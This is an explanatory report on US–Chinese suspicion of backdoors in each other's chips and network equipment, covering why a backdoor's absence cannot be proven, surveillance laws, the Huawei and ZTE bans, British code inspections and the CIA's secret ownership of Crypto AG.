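# US–Chinese Suspicion of Backdoors in Each Other's Chips and Hardware

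## What a hardware backdoor is and how one could be shown

The United States and China have long bought electronic equipment from each other's companies, and each suspects that some of it could spy on users, report its location or shut down when signalled from abroad. American officials have mainly accused Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Chinese officials respond by pointing to America's record, which includes the CIA's secret co-ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs the country's cybersecurity reviews, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 processor. Nvidia denies having built any. The dispute could also affect a future agreement on AI, because some researchers want to verify compliance using features inside the chips, and American companies design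 many of those chips.

### The terms, and a router that updates itself

A backdoor is a way into a device that someone added on purpose and hid from its owner. It lets someone else read from the device or control it. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an outsider in, whether or not anyone intended it. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes, though a careful saboteur would try to make a backdoor look like one.

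A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. It can be disclosed to the owner, like the lock that a phone company applies to a stolen handset, and it counts as a backdoor only if the owner does not know about it. Interdiction means intercepting equipment during delivery to alter it before it reaches the buyer, so the manufacturer, like the customer, may not know about the change. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a device's hardware, and the manufacturer normally supplies and signs it.

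A home router, the box that connects a household's computers and phones to the internet, shows why that signature matters. Every so often the router contacts its maker's server. If newer firmware is available, the router downloads it and checks a cryptographic signature that only the holder of the maker's secret key could have produced. If the signature is valid, the router installs the firmware and restarts. The check keeps criminals from loading their own firmware, but it doesn't examine what an update does. The maker, and anyone who steals the key or can give the maker orders, can therefore install anything, such as a repair for a known flaw, a program that copies the household's traffic, or firmware that stops the router from ever starting again.

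On 23 March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made consumer routers from the US market unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security clears them. The FCC (2026) fact sheet cites security gaps that attackers had exploited and three hacking campaigns, Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, that involved foreign-made routers. This is evidence of vulnerabilities rather than backdoors, because the fact sheet names no manufacturer and describes no function that a manufacturer had hidden.

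Routers already in people's homes were harder to deal with. The rules generally prohibit changes to approved models on the list, but a blanket waiver allows critical firmware updates, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026). Another firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), noted in April that the waiver would expire on 1 March 2027 and that the FCC had not decided what would follow. Ending the updates would leave newly discovered flaws open to any attacker, while continuing them would preserve the foreign maker's access to the routers.

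### Why a buyer can prove presence but hardly absence

An engineer can prove that a backdoor exists with a single example, such as an undocumented login that she uses to take control of a device. Anyone with the same model can repeat the test, so the remaining dispute is about who put the login there and why. She can't prove that a modern chip has no backdoor, because she would have to search all of it and there is far too much to search.

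Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion transistors, and a hidden circuit might need only a tiny fraction of them. Testing from the outside would probably miss it. The circuit could, for example, respond only to one secret number 128 binary digits long. There are 2^128 such numbers (about 3.4 × 10^38), and a tester trying a billion every second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. The chip would therefore almost certainly pass any practical test of this kind, whether or not it contained the circuit.

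An inspector could cut a chip open, scan its layers and compare them with the design. This requires the design files, which chipmakers guard closely, and a reliable way to compare them with the scan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists matching a scanned layout to its design description as an open research problem. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory followed the design, which could itself contain a backdoor.

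Manufacturers usually deliver firmware without its human-readable source code. Specialists can reconstruct part of what the firmware does, but the next update may replace the code they studied. A clean report therefore applies only to the device as it was on the day of the inspection.

The chips a buyer inspects may also differ from the ones it uses, because cutting a chip open destroys it. If someone has altered one unit in a thousand and the buyer opens a hundred at random, the chance that all hundred are clean is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. Interdiction makes detection even less likely, since whoever intercepts a shipment has usually chosen the recipient, and inspecting a unit bought in a shop can't show whether that shipment was altered.

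Buyers can still limit what a backdoor could do by keeping a device off the internet, monitoring what it transmits and refusing updates that their own staff have not examined. A backdoor that leaks data, for example, needs some path out. But these precautions do not show whether a backdoor exists. Nor can an innocent vendor prove by technical means that its product has none, and it can offer little beyond access for inspectors and its word.

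### Five grades of evidence

Because it is possible to prove that hardware contains a backdoor but not that it has none, much depends on the evidence behind an accusation. The cases between the United States and China fall into five grades of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest.

1. Documented operation. Internal records, court files or the participants' own accounts show that somebody built or used the backdoor. Crypto AG belongs here.
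2. Undocumented component or function found by inspection. Engineers can point to the thing, for instance a radio that the parts list omits. Its purpose remains open, because a maintenance modem that someone left out of the paperwork looks much like a spying device.
3. Vulnerability without proof of intent. The flaw is real and an attacker could use it, but an honest mistake would explain it equally well.
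4. Legal power over the vendor. A government could order the company to help. Whether it ever has is a separate matter.
5. Inference from motive. A rival state would gain from a backdoor, so the accuser supposes that one exists.

The order reflects how well the evidence supports the claim that someone deliberately hid a way into the device. It does not rank danger, since an accidental flaw in ten million routers may do more harm than a deliberate one in only ten.

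A useful test of evidence for a backdoor is whether the same evidence would exist without one. Motive and legal power would, because they apply to every product of every company in the country concerned, so they cannot distinguish a rigged router from a clean one. They can still be good reasons not to buy. A government choosing equipment for its power grid has to consider what another state might make the supplier do in ten years, and a device that is clean today offers little assurance about that. But officials should not present these reasons for caution as a finding that a device contains a backdoor.

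### Laws that can compel a vendor

Legal power is the easiest grade for both governments to document, because the statutes are public. American officials usually cite the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep what they learn of it secret. Under Article 14, an intelligence department "may require any relevant department, organization or citizen" to assist, in the English version on the legal website China Justice Observer. Article 10 applies to intelligence work both at home and abroad. Article 17 allows officers to requisition communications equipment and premises, and under Article 28 anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to fifteen days or prosecuted.

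The law does not mention backdoors or product design. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and Article 27 gives people a right to report abuses. But the law does not require a court to approve a request before a company has to comply.

Beijing replied in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019*. Geng called the American reading of the 2017 law one-sided, pointed to its protective clauses and observed that the United States and its allies have similar laws. He said China "has not asked and will not ask" companies to collect data stored in other countries by installing backdoors or breaking local law. A month later Premier Li Keqiang said that telling companies to spy was "not consistent with Chinese law", as Fox Business reported in *Premier*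 (2019). Both are policy statements by the government that holds power under that law, and none of the law's clauses repeats the promise. Geng's version also covers only the collection of data and does not address disabling equipment.

In 2015, American officials objected to a draft Chinese counterterrorism law that appeared to require backdoors and the surrender of encryption keys. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a Chinese ministry spokesman replied that the law was no different from relevant Western legislation.

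The U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) requires telephone carriers to keep their networks capable of interception under a court order or other lawful authority, and requires makers of switching equipment to supply the necessary features. The act does not let any agency require a specific design, and a carrier need not decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. An interception on the carrier's premises also requires action by one of the carrier's employees. The interception function is therefore not a backdoor to the carrier, since the statute is public and the carrier operates the function itself.

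Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act matters more to a buyer in China, because it concerns foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the surveillance procedures for up to a year at a time, and the government then directs companies to help, without a separate order for each target. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that can be made to help. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the range now includes any service provider with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, apart from places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that this covers "a dizzying range of U.S. companies". It seems doubtful that the new definition covers a firm that only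 sells chips, though it more easily fits one that also runs a cloud service.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but directives already in force bind companies until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports the Brennan Center's date for the end of collection, 17 March 2027. Supporters hope to revive the section through the annual defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). The warrant that reformers want to add would protect only Americans.

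In 2017 Senator Ron Wyden asked whether the section allows the government to make a provider "circumvent or weaken" encryption. Intelligence officials replied that they had not so far sought a court order to make a company alter the encryption it offers. The national-security blog emptywheel, in *"Circumventing" Encryption Is Different than "Weakening" or "Altering" It* (2017), pointed out that the answer left out the word "circumvent". A company might also have agreed without an order, and the court does not see individual directives unless a provider challenges them. Gizmodo reported that the officials declined to say whether they had ever asked a company for an encryption backdoor.

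Secrecy rules also make vendors' denials hard to weigh. In a 2025 letter about British surveillance law, Wyden described asking Meta and Google the same question. Meta replied that it had received no order to backdoor its encrypted services. Google said only that if it had received a technical order of that kind, the law would forbid it to say so.

### Data-centre GPUs and why they matter here

Data-centre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200, are processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, often thousands of chips at a time. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the more powerful ones to China, to keep them out of Chinese military programmes and slow China's progress in advanced AI. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 performance limits. The US government has changed the restrictions more than once since then, and in December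 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Baker and colleagues note that the controls cover more than a dozen countries and restrict harmless uses as well as military ones, and suggest that checks on how exported chips are used could replace some outright bans.

Checks of that sort could also help two rivals verify each other's compliance with a treaty to limit dangerous AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking the chips, since advanced AI depends on them and they come from a narrow supply chain. One option is location verification, which checks where an exported chip physically is. In the ping-based form, a trusted server times a signal to the chip and back to work out the farthest away the chip could be. Another option is remote attestation,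 in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and others check the signature with keys that trace back to the manufacturer. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Baker and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the supplier may not be trusted. A vendor-built verification feature, which lets a third party check where a chip is or how it is used, is not a backdoor if the owner knows about it. But it reports to someone other than the owner and normally runs on firmware that the manufacturer signs, so a Chinese operator would have to trust an American company's claim that it does nothing else.

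## The US exclusion of Huawei and ZTE

American carriers had to decide whether to trust Chinese equipment long before anyone proposed checks inside AI chips. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment, and ZTE is a smaller, partly state-owned competitor. Their American customers were mostly small rural carriers that wanted cheap base stations. Between 2012 and 2026, the US government went from advising against the two companies to banning their new products and paying for the removal of old ones. None of these steps required officials to show that a product contained a backdoor, and officials have never published proof of one.

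### The 2012 warning and the 2018 purchasing ban

The House Intelligence Committee investigated both companies for about a year and published its report in October 2012. It concluded that neither could be trusted to be free of foreign state influence, advised the government to keep their parts out of its systems, and urged private carriers to buy from other suppliers. The committee had asked for documents about the companies' finances, their internal Communist Party committees and their dealings with the Chinese state, and it counted their sparse answers against them. It did not review the equipment in depth and wrote that it lacked the expertise to do so. The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot assess. The published case rests on motive and on Beijing's power over the companies, the two weakest grades of evidence. The evasive answers add little, since a Chinese company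 with clean products might also hesitate to give Party records to a foreign legislature.

Later that month Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that an 18-month review ordered by the White House had found no clear evidence that Huawei had spied for China. The reviewers still thought the equipment was risky because it had flaws that hackers could exploit. A White House spokeswoman responded that no classified inquiry had cleared any supplier.

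Huawei accused the committee of relying on rumour and suspected that it wanted to keep Chinese companies out of the American market. In a statement carried by Converge Digest, ZTE objected that the committee had looked at where vendors were based instead of how secure their equipment was, and had left out Western vendors whose Chinese partners made most of the equipment then in American networks.

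The warning became law in Section 889 of the defence authorization act for 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. Since 13 August 2019, the law has barred federal agencies from buying any system that uses the listed equipment as a "substantial or essential component" (quoted on the government's *Section 889 Policies* page). A second part took effect a year later and bars agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment themselves, as the Department of Defense explains. A firm that sells office chairs to the army may therefore have to replace its own Huawei router. The ban also applies to recipients of federal grants and loans, according to *What is Section 889?*, a guide from the defence-industry association NDIA.

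Congress named Huawei and ZTE in the definition of banned equipment, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA*, so these rules applied to both companies without an agency having to make a finding first. To add another company, the defence secretary needs only a reasonable belief that the Chinese government owns it, controls it or is otherwise connected to it.

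Huawei challenged the law in a federal court in Texas in March 2019. It argued mainly that Congress had punished a named company without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. Judge Amos Mazzant rejected the challenge in February 2020. He reasoned that the law was a precaution rather than a punishment, because Congress was deciding how to spend federal money and protect federal networks, and Huawei remained free to sell to everyone else. He therefore did not need to decide whether Huawei had ever spied on anyone.

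### The Entity List, which cut off Huawei's suppliers

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts sales to listed firms but does not directly keep their products out of American networks. The department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on 16 May 2019. Anyone sending them goods or technology subject to US export rules then needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

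The legal test for adding a company to the Entity List was "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it had acted, or might act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the example of an indictment in Brooklyn, in which prosecutors accused Huawei of supplying American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence. Huawei pleaded not guilty. The rule does not allege a backdoor. In August the bureau added 46 more Huawei affiliates because it believed that Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the restrictions, according to its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

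ZTE's trouble with export controls also began with Iran. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegal shipments. In April 2018 the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE after finding that it had lied about disciplining the staff responsible. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban that July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and placed another $400 million in escrow.

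In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on Huawei to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American software or machinery. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such tools, so Huawei lost its normal source of processors. This change was later decisive in Britain's decision to remove Huawei from its 5G networks.

### The Covered List and the bans on sales

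Section 889 left private carriers free to buy from Huawei with their own money. In November 2019 the FCC barred carriers from using subsidies from its Universal Service Fund, which supports rural networks, to buy equipment from companies it designated as security threats. It designated Huawei and ZTE in June 2020, citing their ties with the Chinese state and military, their duties under Chinese intelligence law and known flaws in their products. Huawei challenged the 2019 rule and lost in a federal appeals court in 2021.

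The wider ban grew out of the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in March 2020. It requires the FCC to publish a Covered List of equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans. Congress or certain national security bodies determine which equipment poses that risk, and the FCC lists it. For Huawei and ZTE, the FCC treated Section 889 as the determination, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), a notice about older equipment. The first Covered List, in March 2021, thus gave new legal force to Congress's 2018 decision without any new evidence about the equipment.

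At first, the listing mainly stopped carriers from buying the equipment with federal subsidies. In November 2022 the FCC also stopped authorizing new telecoms and video-surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, as Congress had ordered a year earlier. Most electronic devices that emit radio signals need this authorization before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. For three other Chinese companies, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the rules covered only certain uses, including public safety and the surveillance of critical infrastructure. Hikvision and Dahua appealed, and in 2024 the court upheld most of the order but threw out the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure as "unjustifiably broad".

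Models that the FCC had approved before the 2022 rules stayed on sale. In October 2025 the agency created a procedure for stopping their import and marketing, and on 26 June 2026 it applied this to all equipment added to the list by the end of 2024. Owners may keep using what they have. In its notice, the FCC endorsed a submission from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. CTIA said that Congress or security agencies had found all the affected makers "subject to the control, direction, or influence of foreign adversary countries", which is a finding about who could give a company orders. According to the FCC, no commenter disputed the security concerns. Most objections came from small dealers with unsold stock, including one whose entire revenue came from Hikvision products.

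In July 2026 the FCC addressed components in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). It will no longer authorize another company's device if the device contains a "logic-bearing" component (broadly, a chip or module that processes data) from a listed company and would have been banned if the listed company had produced it. The order also requires full certification for any change that a listed company makes to its equipment, and it gives a new definition of critical infrastructure.

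Since December 2025 the list has also included whole classes of product based on where they are made. Foreign-made drones came first, followed in March 2026 by the consumer routers described earlier. These entries partly address ZTE's 2012 complaint, because they also apply to Western brands that manufacture abroad. The FCC has softened the restrictions by exempting particular models from Netgear, Amazon and others, and in May it extended the firmware waiver for existing routers from March 2027 into 2029.

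In September, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Commerce Committee introduced a bill to give Congress more say over the FCC's Covered List (Neenan, 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*). On 29 October, the FCC voted to stop Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). Those laboratories measure such things as radio interference, so a passing result was never evidence that a device had no hidden functions.

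### Paying carriers to remove what they had bought

The ban on new sales did not remove equipment that was already installed, so Congress set up a fund to help carriers "rip and replace" it. Carriers initially asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC approved costs of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, so in 2022 each successful applicant received 39.5 per cent of its approved amount. Many could not finish the work with that money, and some could not start it.

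In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the $3.08 billion the programme still lacked. The agency repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a $3.57 billion auction of radio spectrum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). Mobile companies' bids therefore paid for most of the programme.

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counts 126 projects, one per application, from carriers with two million customers or fewer. By mid-June 2026, the carriers had certified that 53 were complete. Only 13 were complete in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The deadline for most projects was 8 May, and the FCC gave extensions to most of the carriers still working. By the end of May, the FCC had approved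 claims worth $1.49 billion, about 30 per cent of the approved costs.

Verifying the removals has also been difficult. One Utah provider agreed to pay $11,000 after it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment (Law360, *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*). The FCC proposed to fine another company $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors in. In August 2026, a House investigation found wider gaps in the federal effort to remove Chinese telecom risks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*).

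### What British inspectors found in Huawei's code

The most detailed public evidence about Huawei's equipment comes from Britain, whose largest carrier, BT, began buying it in 2005. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, but the staff held British security clearances and took technical direction from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and later from its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Huawei gave them source code for products used in British networks. They searched it for flaws, tested the equipment and reported their findings to the government and the carriers.

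The HCSEC Oversight Board, chaired by a senior intelligence official, reported on the centre's work each year from 2015. In its *1st Annual Report*, the board drew "considerable confidence" from Ernst & Young's audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. For three years the board concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risk to national security, for the last time in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

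In its *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the HCSEC Oversight Board cut this to "limited assurance" because inspectors had found problems in how Huawei built its software. The most serious problem was in matching the code they read to the code that carriers ran. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that a device executes. If inspectors can compile the source themselves and get exactly the same machine code that is running in the network, their findings apply to the network. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre generally could not do this, so its staff might have spent months studying code that differed from what carriers ran.

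The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gave examples of poor engineering. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the inspectors counted 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some old enough to have publicly known flaws. An engineer who fixed one copy could easily miss the others. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any government until then. Fortune (2019) pointed out that someone who exploited the flaws could have stopped a network from working.

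The NCSC nevertheless did not believe that the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference", and Huawei quoted this in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019). The company also announced a programme to overhaul its software engineering. The following year the board reported limited progress, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices*. The inspectors had meanwhile found a vulnerability that they considered "nationally significant". According to Total Telecom's *GCHQ reports serious and systematic defects in Huawei software and security*, they again blamed bad engineering and did not believe that anyone had exploited the defects.

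All this is evidence of vulnerabilities but does not prove intent. The NCSC's statement about state interference is an expert opinion on the defects it found, from an agency with no motive to favor Huawei. The statement is strong evidence against a crude backdoor spread across the company's products, but much weaker evidence against one placed in a single customer's update or in machine code that nobody could match to its source code.

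It is also hard to say how far Huawei fell below its competitors. Guo Ping, then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, noted that the centre examined only Huawei, and he called for the rest of the industry to undergo the same tests. No comparable public reports exist for Ericsson or Nokia. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, told the BBC in 2019 that Huawei's security engineering resembled that of the year 2000, but he published no measurements of other companies' code that would let readers check the comparison.

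### Reports that someone used Huawei equipment to spy

In February 2020 American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through lawful-interception interfaces, which carriers must provide for legal wiretaps. They claimed that Huawei had kept this access since 2009 without telling the carriers, and that Washington had shared the intelligence with Britain and Germany. They did not say whether they had seen Huawei use the access. Huawei replied that only the carriers' authorized staff could reach the interfaces, and that entering a customer's network unnoticed would be impossible.

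A secret route of this kind would be a backdoor by any definition. Publishing the details would raise the claim to the second-highest grade, a function found by inspection, but the officials published none. Outsiders can confirm only that the interfaces exist and that the manufacturer knows how they work, which is equally true of Ericsson's and Nokia's equipment. Such interfaces can be abused. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on the interception functions in Ericsson switches on Vodafone's Greek network and listened to the prime minister's calls, apparently without Ericsson's help.

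The Vodafone Italy case is better supported by evidence, but it has a more ordinary explanation. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that the carrier had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment between 2009 and 2011, including a Telnet service in home routers. Telnet is an old method of remote login that engineers often use for diagnosis. According to Bloomberg, Huawei promised to remove the service, but Vodafone's testers later found it still there, and Huawei then said that it needed it for manufacturing. Vodafone rejected the word "backdoor". It said the service was a diagnostic function that Huawei had failed to remove after development and that nobody could have reached from the internet, and it had no evidence of unauthorized access. Huawei described the problems as old flaws that it had since fixed. The case meets the standard of an undocumented function found by inspection, and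 Huawei's false assurance that it had removed the service counts against the company, but the purpose Vodafone gave for the service is entirely plausible.

*Le Monde*, relying on unnamed sources, reported in January 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had paid for and built, had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Chinese officials called the story absurd, and the head of the African Union's commission also dismissed it. Huawei had supplied much of the building's computer equipment, but said that any leak had not come from its technology. If the transfers took place, they are evidence of Chinese espionage, but they do not show which device sent the data or whether its maker was involved. A Chinese contractor with access to the building could have set up the same transfers on American-made servers.

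In December 2021, Bloomberg reported the case that comes closest to what American officials fear. Former officials told its reporters that in 2012 Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a software update for Huawei equipment in an Australian operator's network. The code copied traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. The officials blamed Chinese spies among the technicians who maintained the network, and did not claim that Huawei's leadership knew. Huawei answered that it could not reasonably respond to unnamed sources who identified no product or update, and that nobody had ever produced tangible evidence of intentional wrongdoing. The code or the investigators' files would make this a documented operation, the strongest grade of evidence, but Bloomberg could show neither. It relied on the matching accounts of several people in a position to know, which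 are stronger evidence than an inference from motive but cannot be tested by outside engineers. The NSA, which had broken into Huawei's own servers, has not published evidence of a backdoor either.

### The argument from future updates

Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024) criticizes politicians for accusing Huawei of mass spying without much public evidence. This is a fair description of the record, but the better case for exclusion does not depend on any past spying.

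A mobile network runs for ten years or more, during which the vendor sends software updates and often logs in to fix faults. Chinese law lets the state demand a company's help in secret. An update during a crisis could therefore make equipment harmful even if it was harmless when the carrier bought it, and replacing it would take years. If the chance of a forced hostile update were, for illustration, one per cent in any year, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10 per cent. Even a perfect inspection on the day of purchase would not reduce that risk.

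The Australian government openly adopted this reasoning in August 2018. It told carriers that they might fail to protect their 5G networks if they used vendors likely to receive extrajudicial directions from a foreign government. The guidance kept Huawei and ZTE out of those networks without naming any company or flaw.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would refuse any order to spy on customers, and the company offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments. Being caught spying would ruin Huawei's foreign business, but that threat deters the company more than it deters the Chinese government, which can give the company orders. In a war over Taiwan, for example, Beijing might care little about Huawei's sales in Europe. Foreign governments also have no way to check in advance whether Huawei would keep its promises.

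A stronger objection is that the risk depends on how a carrier uses the equipment. Besides vetting updates, a carrier can supervise the vendor's engineers, mix suppliers so that no single one can shut down the whole network, and keep risky vendors away from the central systems that route calls and data. Encryption between users protects the content of their messages even if a base station is compromised. These measures work better against spying than against sabotage, because a base station can disrupt service by ceasing to transmit, even if it can't read any messages. Cutting off a vendor's updates is also risky, and the FCC judged continued updates to be the smaller danger when it extended its router waiver.

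The argument also applies to any vendor whose government can secretly compel it to cooperate. A Chinese official who accepts this argument has good reason to keep American processors out of Chinese data centres, even if nobody finds a backdoor in them.

### Why Britain excluded Huawei despite the inspections

In January 2020 the British government labelled Huawei a "high risk vendor", barred it from the core of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35 per cent. The NCSC explained that Beijing could order the company to act against British interests, and that the work at Banbury had shown Huawei's engineering to be poor and its processes opaque. The agency believed that the limits would be enough to manage the risk.

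Six months later the government reversed course and banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020. It also told carriers to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers estimated that this would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years. The American export rule of May 2020 had changed the situation, because it would force Huawei to redesign its products around chips from other suppliers. The inspectors had not discovered a backdoor in the meantime. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer expect to manage the risk, because a decade of knowledge about the old products would be of little use in assessing the new ones. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) partly blames its late publication on the "ongoing significant analytic effort" on US sanctions. Washington and the governing party's own MPs were also pressing the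 government to act against Huawei, and it is hard to say how much the technical reason would have achieved alone.

The centre tested inspection under unusually good conditions. Huawei handed over its source code, the staff had security clearance, and the centre had independent auditors and ten years to do the work. Carriers could use its findings to press Huawei to fix particular flaws. But the board's confidence fell as the inspectors learned more, and they could never vouch for all the software running in British networks. A Chinese laboratory examining the firmware of an American GPU would need the same access, plus a way to reproduce the exact machine code of every release. It would also have to start again whenever the manufacturer changed the chip. The board issued a report in June 2021, but the next had gone unpublished for almost two years when City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei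 watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* appeared.

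## Crypto AG and the NSA's interception of equipment

The public evidence that American agencies have tampered with equipment is much stronger than any the US government has published against Huawei. A CIA history describes how the agency secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the cipher machines it sold to foreign governments. Leaked papers from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, describe staff opening parcels of network equipment and altering the equipment before delivery. Chinese officials cite both cases when the US government accuses Chinese companies.

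### Who owned Crypto AG

Crypto AG's founder, Boris Hagelin, had made his fortune supplying cipher machines to the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951 he had dinner in Washington with the American codebreaker William Friedman and agreed to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved. The National Security Archive (2020), a research group that publishes declassified records, calls this a "gentlemen's understanding".

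In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy Crypto AG for about $5.75 million and split the cost equally. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies. The BND came to fear exposure, and in 1993 it sold its half to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA kept the company until 2018, when it sold the remaining assets.

The main source for this history is *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a *Washington Post* investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF. It draws on a 96-page CIA history from 2004 and an oral history that German officials compiled in 2008. Both agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the papers were genuine.

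GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the country's intelligence services, reached the same view in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, although it found factual mistakes about Switzerland. The history ends in the mid-1990s, so the claim that the CIA stayed until 2018 relies on what current and former officials told the *Post*. Through the mid-1990s, Crypto AG is a documented operation, the strongest grade of evidence, and no accusation against a Chinese company is nearly as well supported.

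### How the NSA weakened the machines

A cipher machine of this kind turns a secret key into a long stream of seemingly random characters and adds one of them to each character of the message. The recipient's machine uses the same key to produce the same stream and subtract it. If the stream repeats, an eavesdropper can line up two passages encrypted with the same stretch of it and subtract one from the other. The stream then cancels out, because (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂. An analyst can often work out both messages from the difference.

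In the mid-1960s, an NSA analyst, Peter Jenks, realized that a skilled mathematician could design an electronic circuit whose output looked random but repeated often enough for the agency to break it. Hagelin needed outside help to move from mechanical gears to electronics, and the NSA designed all the inner workings of his company's first fully electronic machine, the H-460 of 1967. From then on, Crypto made at least two versions of its products, with secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest of the world. The rigging could cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds.

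The weakness in Crypto AG's machines was a backdoor, because it was deliberate and hidden from the owner, though Miller writes that the NSA did not install crude "back doors". The machines did not reveal their keys, and the agency still had to intercept the messages itself.

In 1979 the two agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, to present their designs to Crypto's engineers as his own. According to the BND's history, a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". If someone discovered the flaw, the company had to be able to pass it off as an engineering or user error. An inspector who found it would probably have reported an ordinary vulnerability. British inspectors came to a similar conclusion about Huawei's code, and the Crypto case makes that conclusion a little less certain. However, Huawei's software was far more disorderly than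 a saboteur would have needed.

### The buyers, and what the agencies read

More than 120 countries used Crypto's equipment between the 1950s and the 2000s. The files list at least 62 customers, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, India, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican, as well as NATO members such as Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

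During the Camp David peace talks in 1978, the NSA monitored the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo. It intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq war and could read 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's traffic. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States passed intelligence on Argentina's forces to Britain.

Neither China nor the Soviet Union was ever a Crypto AG customer, because both suspected the company's ties to the West. The CIA still learned something about them from other countries' messages about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing. Chinese officials who cite Crypto AG are therefore describing something the United States did to other countries.

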